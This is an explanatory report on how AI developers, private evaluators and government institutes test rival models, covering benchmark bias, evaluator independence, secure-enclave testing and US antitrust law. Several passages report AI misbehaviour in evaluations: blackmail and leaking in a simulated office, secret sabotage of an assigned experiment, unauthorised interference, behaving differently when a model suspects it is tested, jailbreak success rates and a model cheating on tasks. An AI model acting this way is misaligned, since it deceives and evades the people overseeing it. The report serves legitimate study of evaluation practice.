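| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt | Reasoning setting |
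|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No | Lowest |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes | Off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No | Low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes | Not stated |

Claude finished behind two rivals, although Anthropic called those gaps very small. Its lead over GPT-5 is harder to interpret because Claude ran with a system prompt that had recently gained instructions on being even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic wrote that such prompts can noticeably change the results, so they may explain part of the gap. They can't explain the whole ranking, since Gemini came first without one. A fairer design would have run every model both with and without a system prompt.

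The timing also dated the comparison quickly, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 the day before.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked its marks against those of GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of individual pairs. A similar check with human graders produced only 85% agreement. Anthropic also reported a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' scores for the models, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama's very low score dominates the calculation. If Claude had wrongly given both Claude models five extra points, and an unbiased grader agreed with it about the other four models, the correlation would still be about 0.98. Yet without those points, the Claude models would be about level with GPT-5.

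The rival grader's scores, which Anthropic published for a sample of 250 prompts, are more useful. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that avoided the request, while Claude marked the pair of answers as uneven. Llama's 66% score therefore depends partly on how strict the grader was.

Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected another result, raising the reported share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. This moved the model from behind Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just ahead of both. A correction that favours the publisher's own product invites suspicion, but Anthropic recorded it in a public change log and had released the prompts, so anyone could check it.

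### Comparisons from 2026

Meta, which makes the Llama models, published a much broader comparison, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on 28 April 2026. It compares Meta's new model, Muse Spark, with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on dozens of tests. On Anthropic's public blackmail and leaking test, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, Gemini in about 51%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude in none. Meta also reported that its model resisted several kinds of attack less well than GPT-5.4 or Claude.

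In Meta's summary table, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of dangerous biology prompts, against 95.4% for Claude, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini. These refusal scores are among Meta's strongest results, but they need a closer look because Meta tested its own finished product with all its safeguards, as noted by an asterisk. It tested the rivals through their APIs, without any extra protections in their consumer apps.

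The same table gives Muse Spark's rate of wrongly refusing harmless cybersecurity questions as 11.0%, close to Claude's 10.5%. But Muse Spark's figure is for the model without the product's safeguards. With them, the rate rose to 17.6% in one mode and 30.3% in the other. The table therefore combines the refusals of the guarded product with the helpfulness of the unguarded model, and no customer could get both. Meta disclosed all these numbers, but in different parts of a report more than 150 pages long.

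Meta's next report, in July, shows why readers should be careful when comparing editions. Both summary tables include the same jailbreak benchmark, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate is 81.7% in the first and 51.0% in the second. The model's name was the same in both, so the difference probably comes from a change in the attacks, the settings or the service behind the API.

The first example in Anthropic's own follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), is a rival's failure. In a simulation, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while none of the Claude models did.

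As precautions, the researchers used GPT-5.5 as the judge, published all 240 transcripts and warned that the results were "not a broad model ranking". They also disclosed that they had developed the scenario mainly by testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of secret sabotage could plausibly be between 34% and 74%, and a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

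The decision to emphasise secrecy favoured Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but both told the team what they had done. It is reasonable to treat secret sabotage as worse, because the team can't correct a change it doesn't know about. Gemini would also have ranked worst on a count of all interference, with 19 of 20 runs. Even so, a headline about AI agents that override their instructions would have applied to Claude too.

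### When research counts as advertising

A developer that considers a comparison misleading can sue in the United States under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, which applies to companies that misrepresent their own or another company's products "in commercial advertising or promotion" (reprinted in Beebe 2019). According to *Private Remedies for False or Misleading Advertising*, courts generally require a false or misleading statement of fact that is likely to deceive a substantial part of its audience. The statement must also matter to buyers, concern goods in interstate commerce, and have caused harm or be likely to cause it.

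Some comparisons are plainly advertising. Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, Anthropic ran a campaign that mocked the idea of advertisements in chatbots, which Altman called "clearly dishonest" (Fortune, 2026). A technical report on a company's website is harder to classify. Under the usual test, described in Arnold & Porter's *Not Just for Consumers* (2011), a statement is advertising if it is commercial speech by a competitor, is meant to influence customers to buy, and reached enough of them.

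The test comes from a dispute between publishers. In the late 1980s, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) and the American Physical Society published surveys that rated physics journals by cost-effectiveness. Their own journals did well, and those of Gordon & Breach, a commercial publisher, did badly. In *Gordon & Breach Science Publishers v. AIP* (1994), a federal court in New York held that the articles were not advertising but that using them to promote the journals to librarians could be. The societies eventually won because the judge found the surveys reliable. A post on law professor Tushnet's blog (2013) quotes the similar example of a restaurant that displays a newspaper's review in its window, which is commercial speech by the restaurant.

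Later courts have protected the research itself even when a competitor paid for it. In ONY v. Cornerstone (2013), the maker of a drug for premature babies' lungs sued over an article that favoured a rival drug. The appeals court held that scientific conclusions about unsettled questions can't be false advertising, as Tushnet (2013) reports. It also protected excerpts that don't mislead readers about the article's conclusions. CCBJ's *Second Circuit Holds Controverted Scientific Article Non-Actionable Opinion* notes that companies remain liable for fraudulent results or for describing results misleadingly.

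A company loses much of this protection when it turns a study into sales material. PlastiPure published research suggesting that a competitor's plastic released chemicals that act like oestrogen, then summarised it in a three-page sales brochure. In Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure (2014), another appeals court ruled against PlastiPure, holding that advertisements are not immune "simply because their claims are open to scientific or public debate" (quoted in FDLI, 2017). More recently, a third appeals court took the same approach to studies and their promotional use, according to A&O Shearman's *Tenth Circuit Holds That Published Scientific Studies Are Inactionable Opinion*.

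An AI developer that publishes its method, data and caveats faces fairly little legal risk in the United States, even if its rivals dislike the results. The risk increases when sales staff quote a score without the caveats. If Meta told business customers that its model refused more dangerous biology prompts than GPT-5.4, but didn't mention that the models had different safeguards, OpenAI could argue that the claim was misleading. It would still need evidence that the claim deceived customers and affected their decisions. A court that agreed could order Meta to stop making the claim and award damages.

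A cheaper option is the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body that hears complaints about advertising. According to National Law Review, claims about AI are one of its enforcement priorities.

European law puts more of the burden on the advertiser. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006) permits comparative advertising only if it does not mislead, compares products that meet the same needs, and objectively compares features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The European Parliament and Council also recognised that fair comparisons can stimulate competition and benefit consumers.

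The directive defines advertising as a representation in any form a business makes to promote its products, so a blog post could qualify even if its author calls it research. Courts can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims. In Lidl v. Colruyt (2006), a case about supermarket prices, the EU's highest court ruled that an advertiser must also tell the audience where and how to check the details. A developer that advertised a safety score but kept the prompts, settings and method secret might fail that requirement.

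### What a publisher should disclose

The following disclosures would expose most of the slants described above.

| Disclosure | What it lets readers check |
|---|---|
| Every behaviour and model tested, including results left out | Whether the publisher kept only its wins |
| Full prompts, and which models it used to develop them | Whether it searched harder for one company's failures |
| Model versions, dates, system prompts, filters and reasoning settings | Whether the models competed on equal terms |
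| Grading instructions, a sample of graded answers and a second grader's scores | Whether the grader favoured its own developer |
| Number of runs and margins of error | Whether a small lead means anything |
| Funding and employers | Who had a stake in the result |
| When rivals received notice, and their replies | Whether they had a chance to correct mistakes |

Publishers may have good reasons to leave out a model. Meta excluded Claude Opus 4.6 from its tests of biological knowledge because Claude refused too many questions, and Meta said so beside the table. Without that note, a reader might have assumed that Claude had done badly or that Meta was avoiding a strong competitor.

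Funding matters most when the publisher appears independent. *From 8B to Frontier* disclosed a grant from BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. Lynch and colleagues listed their employers, which included Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute. They also said that the lead author did the work during an Anthropic fellowship.

Advance notice is the least common of these disclosures. Anthropic's even-handedness report doesn't mention notifying the four rival developers and includes no replies from them. With advance notice, OpenAI could have objected that its model was tested without a system prompt, and Anthropic could have rerun the test before publication. In the joint evaluation that summer, OpenAI linked to Anthropic's findings about its models and recommended reading both reports.

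Advance notice also gives the rival time to prepare a public attack, close the tester's account or quietly fix only the prompts that failed. The tester can reduce these risks by finishing the test and saving dated transcripts before giving notice, then allowing a short period, perhaps five working days, for corrections. If the rival fixes a real danger in that time, the public benefits, and the report can include both the old and new results.

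### Whether publishing prompts spoils the test

The main objection to publishing a test's full prompts is that developers will train their models to pass it. This may already have happened with the blackmail test. Meta's model took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases in April 2026, about ten months after Anthropic released the test. By 9 July, the updated model's rate was 1.1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Meta may have made the model safer in general, or the model may have learned only to handle this kind of scenario. The updated model also did better on a private Meta test of flattery, but that is a different behaviour, and the failure rate fell only from 57.9% to 49.2%.

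Models may also recognise a published test. Meta found that the first Muse Spark voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 17.6% of cases on public benchmarks, but in only 1.0% on Meta's private tests. The model may have read about the public tests during training, or the private ones may have seemed more realistic. Such suspicions may affect how a model behaves. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it thought it was being tested.

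The other objection, that publishing prompts can spread dangerous knowledge, applies to tests about pathogens but barely to a test scenario about an office affair. For some biology tests, Meta told readers to request the questions from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that created them. This keeps the questions off the open internet but lets a qualified critic check the result.

For most other tests, a publisher can release some of the prompts and keep the rest private. Suppose Firm A writes 1,000 prompts, publishes 800 and keeps a random 200 private. A year later, Firm B's new model fails 2% of the public prompts and 12% of the private ones. The gap suggests that the model learned the published prompts, and 12% is the better estimate of how it behaves. Firm B will have reason to distrust prompts that only its competitor has seen, so Firm A should give them to someone who doesn't sell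 a competing model.

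## Handing the test to an independent body or a government

An independent evaluator that doesn't sell a competing model can run the whole test as well as keep the prompts private, so that Firm A never uses Firm B's model. Firm A may suggest dangers to look for, and Firm B gives the evaluator access under a separate contract. The evaluator runs the prompts, reads the answers and reports the details to Firm B. Firm A and the public learn only what that contract allows, such as whether the model crossed a danger threshold.

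Giving the test to an outside evaluator removes most of Firm A's opportunities for abuse. Firm A receives no answers to train on, and its engineers have no reason to discuss launch dates with Firm B's. But the evaluator holds secrets from every developer it works for. Even its calendar is sensitive, because a booking to test an unreleased model suggests when that model will launch. An evaluator that leaked such facts from one client to another could help rivals coordinate without meeting.

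### Who tests now, and on what terms

Developers invite several outside bodies to test their models before release. METR, the California non-profit that compared the safety policies, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but accepts free access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its published tests appear under the older name.

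CAISI gets more access to developers' models than any rival would. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and staff from other government agencies may take part in the evaluations. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

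The Future of Life Institute collected developers' terms for outside evaluators in late 2025.

| Developer | Longest access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two to three weeks | OpenAI approves reports on unreleased models; evaluators may publish their own tests of released ones |
| Google DeepMind | Three to five weeks | Its own staff rate the results and write the reports |
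| xAI | More than five weeks | Evaluators publish after xAI's review and possible cuts |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Evaluators publish after Anthropic's review and possible cuts |
| Z.ai | Not stated | Evaluators may publish without approval after release |

Google DeepMind's external evaluators have the least control. They choose their own methods, but the company decides how serious their findings are and doesn't name the evaluators. Evaluators can also have very little time before a launch. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic launched it.

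The rules on independence are still loose. The European code of practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, but exempts those that have shown their model is as safe as an existing one or that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators that includes METR, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, but developers can still hire evaluators who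 don't follow it.

### When a developer pays for the test

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished and very difficult maths problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch didn't disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

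OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and that a contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding sooner. Epoch admitted it should have been more open, and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so it could check whether a model did worse on those. Fifty problems is too few for a precise check, because a model that solves 25% of problems on average could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on a random 50.

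Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from knowing a test without training on it, for instance by using the questions to choose between versions of its model. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that customers could buy, and it solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so Epoch's score wasn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. An evaluator with no ties to OpenAI would have persuaded people of this more easily.

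FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and developers want high scores on it. If a test measured dangerous abilities instead, a sponsor that had the questions could train its model to refuse exactly those questions, while its rivals' models took the test unprepared.

### When a competitor buys the evaluator

Scale AI sold developers training data that its workers had written or labelled, and also tested AI models. In February 2025 the US government institute that became CAISI chose Scale as its first outside evaluator. Four months later Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta.

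Scale said that it would stay independent and protect its customers' data, but its biggest customers pulled back without waiting to see whether it would. Google reportedly planned to move most of its work elsewhere, and OpenAI wound down its own. The instructions that developers gave Scale's workers showed what the developers were trying to teach their models, and a promise of confidentiality is less reassuring when a competitor owns half the company.

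Developers have since taken over smaller testing companies. In August 2025 Anthropic hired the team behind Humanloop, whose software helped businesses test products built on various developers' models, and Humanloop closed its service. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which makes popular software for attacking and testing models. Anthropic had used Promptfoo in its training course for customers. Promptfoo's basic tool is open source and runs on the user's computer, so OpenAI would not automatically see a rival's tests. These deals are less worrying than Meta's because both companies sold testing tools rather than their own assessments of models.

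A developer can protect itself with a contract that lets it end the test and have its data destroyed before a competitor completes the purchase of a stake in the evaluator.

### When some clients get more practice

An evaluator can favour some developers even if none of them owns it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test private versions there and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

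Choosing the best of 27 scores would raise a model's ranking even if the versions were identical. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 will on average be about 20 points too high.

The large developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got about 20% of all the Arena's data and Google about 19%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together got about 30%. To measure how much this data helped, they trained a small model with different amounts of it. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% without any.

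The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could ask for private tests. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI developer whose models the Arena ranked, so they had a commercial interest too. The researchers' main remedy is for an evaluator to give every developer the same number of private attempts and publish all the scores, and it doesn't depend on whose estimates are right.

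### Taking the choice of evaluator away from developers

An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please it. Evidence from environmental auditing suggests that changing this arrangement can make a large difference. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, covering 473 factories. Factories normally hired their own auditors, but for about half of them the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

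AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. This would work less well than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test whether a model helps to make biological weapons, and such tests are harder to repeat than measurements of a factory's smoke. Repeat tests would still be useful, because an evaluator that expects someone to rerun a tenth of its prompts has less reason to be lenient with a client.

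### Governments as interested parties

A government has reasons to care which developers do well, even if it doesn't sell a rival model. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The centre also aims to shape "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI", according to a NIST presentation from March 2026 (NIST (2026)).

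CAISI published its first report on a Chinese developer on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

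Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called CAISI's report on DeepSeek "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". Hartford makes AI models with the refusals removed, and so has an interest in defending open ones. Hartford is wrong that CAISI left out other open models, since one of the four American models was OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download. But it is fair to object that outsiders can't repeat CAISI's private benchmarks, and that CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives in the answers without a similar test for American ones. Hartford also notes that a downloaded model runs on the user's own computer and sends nothing to China, so concerns about DeepSeek's app don't apply to it.

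CAISI's later reports are more even-handed.

| Model | Report | Against the model | In its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Late 2025 | Heavily censored in Chinese | Relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Never refused to build software exploits in 10 tasks | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |
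| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026, with UK AISI | Never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks; leading models did in 20 on average | Stronger than GLM-5.2 |

The finding on cost reversed one from 2025, when CAISI reported that an American model performed as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less. An agency that only wanted to promote American products would be unlikely to have published the new result.

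### How CAISI measured an eight-month gap

To compare models that had taken different tests, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model's chance of success on the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

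CAISI scored the models' abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI took some trouble to be fair. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure that it had set the model up properly. The gap still depends on which tests it chose. DeepSeek's model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the science and maths tests but fell well behind on three others:

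| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| Translating programs into another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract visual puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The last two use questions that aren't public. This may be why they show a gap, since a developer can't train its model on questions it hasn't seen, but it also means DeepSeek can't check the result. The result also depends on CAISI's decision to weight its five subjects equally, which gave one set of abstract puzzles as much influence as three maths tests together.

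According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own paper put the model about three to six months behind. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagreed by only two to five months. CAISI's announcement made the disagreement look much larger by contrasting its own result with DeepSeek's most flattering benchmarks.

The safeguard results need the same care as Meta's comparison. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add for its customers, but it tested the American models' safeguards with their filters on. This is a reasonable way to measure what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, and CAISI explained it, but a business can't use it to judge how safe Z.ai's own service is. In the tests of ability, CAISI switched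 the American models' filters off, so it measured versions that ordinary customers can't get.

In one of its main findings, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI reached the same conclusion on its own narrow hacking tasks. Britain is a close US ally and often works with CAISI, so a similar result from a country outside that partnership would be stronger evidence.

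CAISI's publication record is the clearest sign of national interest. NIST lists five reports on named Chinese models since September 2025. The comparable entry for an American model dates from before June 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has tested many American models since then, but mostly under agreements that keep the details private. The public reports therefore describe Chinese models' weaknesses in detail and include American models mainly as stronger models for comparison.

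### What a government can do with a result

American developers also have reasons to be careful with a government tester. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, can take a model off the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. The government is also a customer, and CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI products.

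Political control over testing may be growing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to two presidential advisers. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could speed up decisions, but it would also bring the officials who judge the models closer to those who decide which companies to favour.

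Britain also has mixed interests. UK AISI tests models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2025 the British government signed agreements with both companies to explore using their models in public services. The OpenAI agreement also covered possible investment in British data centres. This is not evidence that either institute has altered a result, but a developer should ask who else in the government will see its model and what they may do with the findings.

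### Testing without revealing the prompts or the model

Some of these conflicts would matter less if the evaluator never saw the model and the developer never saw the prompts. Keeping only the prompts secret is fairly easy. NIST, for example, has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the model secret from the evaluator as well requires special technology.

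The most practical option is a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted even from the machine's owner. A test would work like this:

1. Firm B encrypts its model, and the evaluator encrypts its prompts.
2. Both inspect the program that will run the test and note its hash.
3. The chip signs a statement giving the hash of the program it has loaded. If it matches, each side sends its key to the enclave.
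4. The enclave runs the prompts, grades the answers and releases only the score.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI. The pilot used GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) and a public set of biology questions as stand-ins. It showed that the steps work together, but not that they work at the size and speed of a modern test. NIST reports that CAISI has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined.

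In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from enclaves made by several leading manufacturers, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The server should therefore be kept in a building that neither Firm B nor the evaluator controls. If the enclave releases only the score, nobody can check the grading. The two sides could agree to release a random 50 answers, though this would reduce secrecy.

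A zero-knowledge proof would solve a narrower problem by stopping Firm B from quietly substituting a safer model for the test. It lets Firm B prove mathematically that a particular model gave a particular answer without revealing the model, although Firm B still sees the prompt. The method is slow. A 2024 prototype called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a fairly small model. At that rate, proving 10,000 answers could take one machine 104 days.

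The two techniques protect secrets from a tester that both sides already consider competent, but they don't help the evaluator decide what to ask or judge whether the grader is any good.

### Choosing between a rival, a private evaluator and a government

In autumn 2026 a government body (CAISI), a rival developer (Anthropic) and a private firm (Irregular) all examined GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released on 14 August. CAISI published its assessment 34 days after the release and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic followed 12 days later with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. At the end of October, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3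 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered Irregular's tests, in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks and broke instructions.

The three agreed that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. Anthropic had the most obvious conflict of interest, because its report made a competitor look reckless and defended its own decision to restrict a similar model. Irregular had a less visible one, because it had tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, another of Z.ai's rivals, under its former name, Pattern Labs. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests, which limits the damage either conflict could do.

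| | Rival developer | Private evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Builds similar models and knows how they fail | Often expert in one or two dangers | Can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks |
| Secrecy | Can use whatever it learns | Works for several rivals, and one of them could buy it | Can handle classified material, but may share findings with other agencies |
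| Speed | Can start at once on a public model | Depends on the contract and on staff | Seven days for Kimi K3, 34 for GLM-5.3 |
| Conflict of interest | Gains customers if the model looks bad | Needs developers for access and often for money | Promotes its own industry, buys AI and can ban it |

Quick assessments can be less reliable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release but rested mainly on one benchmark and one simulated company network. Kimi K3 broke all the way through that network in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. The report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on a benchmark where CAISI had reported 21.4% two weeks earlier, with no explanation for the change.

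Firm B loses little by letting a rival test a model already on sale, and adding a second opinion from an evaluator or a university costs little. An unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, should go to a private evaluator or a government institute, because a rival's staff couldn't forget what they saw. If the danger involves classified knowledge, such as nuclear weapons, only a government can run the full test. If the result will influence which of two countries customers buy from, at least one tester should come from a third country.

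## Proposed antitrust exemptions and official guidance

Lawyers deciding whether a company may test a rival's model have less official guidance than they did in 2024. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint 2000 guidelines on how they judged collaborations between competitors, and did not replace them. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should contain. In July two senators introduced a bill to exempt some joint work on AI security from antitrust law.

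### The withdrawn guidelines

The old guidelines were not written for AI, but they gave two conditions under which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One was that the participants' combined market share was 20% or less. The other, for joint research, was that at least three other independent companies had the skills and incentive to do similar work. OpenAI and Anthropic might have met the second condition in 2025, since Google, Meta and xAI were also training advanced models. A project that included all five would probably have failed it. Neither condition protected agreements that are illegal per se, such as price-fixing.

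The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered them out of date, and told companies to rely on statutes and court decisions instead. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

The withdrawal did not make any test illegal, but it gave cautious lawyers another reason to advise against testing. Schnabel and Crane describe the problem in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A researcher who finds a flaw that also affects a rival's model can't contact colleagues there until a lawyer has studied the facts. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and may not bother to make contact. Schnabel and Crane are not neutral. They drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the senators' offices on the bill.

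Several groups, including the research organisation RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked the agencies to cover AI in the new guidance. Just Security reports that the agencies had issued nothing on AI security by about August 2026. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official later said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them. The inquiry seems unfinished, since antitrust experts answering a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

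### Which tests the Schiff–Banks bill would protect

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, with support from one House member of each party. The bill would create two exemptions from federal and state antitrust law. The first would let companies and other private organisations exchange information or assistance about certain AI risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit AI. Neither would change contracts, trade secret law or European competition law, so a tester would still need a rival's permission to jailbreak its model.

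The first exemption expressly covers "evaluating" and "testing", so a cross-developer evaluation could qualify if it examines one of six risks.

| Risk in the bill | Joint work that might qualify |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Comparing account records to trace a distillation campaign |
| AI substantially helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Asking a rival's model for help with a pathogen |
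| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | Testing whether an agent can take over a simulated power grid |
| AI substantially weakens people's ability to monitor it or shut it down | Staging a situation in which a model can lie or resist replacement |
| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that makes one of these dangers likely | Measuring how well a model does AI research |
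| Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI, with one of these results or for the benefit of one of the four countries | Testing protections against theft of a model's weights |

Many ordinary safety tests fall outside this list. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI's tests for scheming would probably have qualified, but its questions about false statements would not have. Tests for flattery, political bias or harmful advice about self-harm would not qualify either. Companies could still run these tests under existing law.

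The list also limits what American developers could do together about an American rival that distils their models. The bill defines unauthorised access to include systematic querying to copy a model's abilities, but such access is a covered risk only if it could lead to one of the other listed dangers or benefits one of the four countries, so lost sales alone would not qualify. The developers might still argue that a small rival planned to release the copied abilities in a downloadable model that criminals could misuse.

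### Purpose, use and proof

Companies qualify only if they act for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk, though the bill's definition lets an "insubstantial part" of what they do serve other purposes. This allowance is realistic for a test between rivals, but a court would have to decide how much commercial benefit disqualifies a company.

A company that receives information must use it for a covered security purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. This limit is vague, but the controls in the earlier model protocol (a small group of testers, access logs and a ban on training) would probably satisfy it. The duty falls on the recipient, so if Firm B shares a warning in good faith and Firm A passes it to its sales staff, Firm A loses its protection but Firm B may keep its own.

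Someone who sues the companies must first show an antitrust violation in the usual way. The companies can then raise the exemption as a defence, but they must prove it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the exemption requires. This favours companies that wrote down their reasons before the test.

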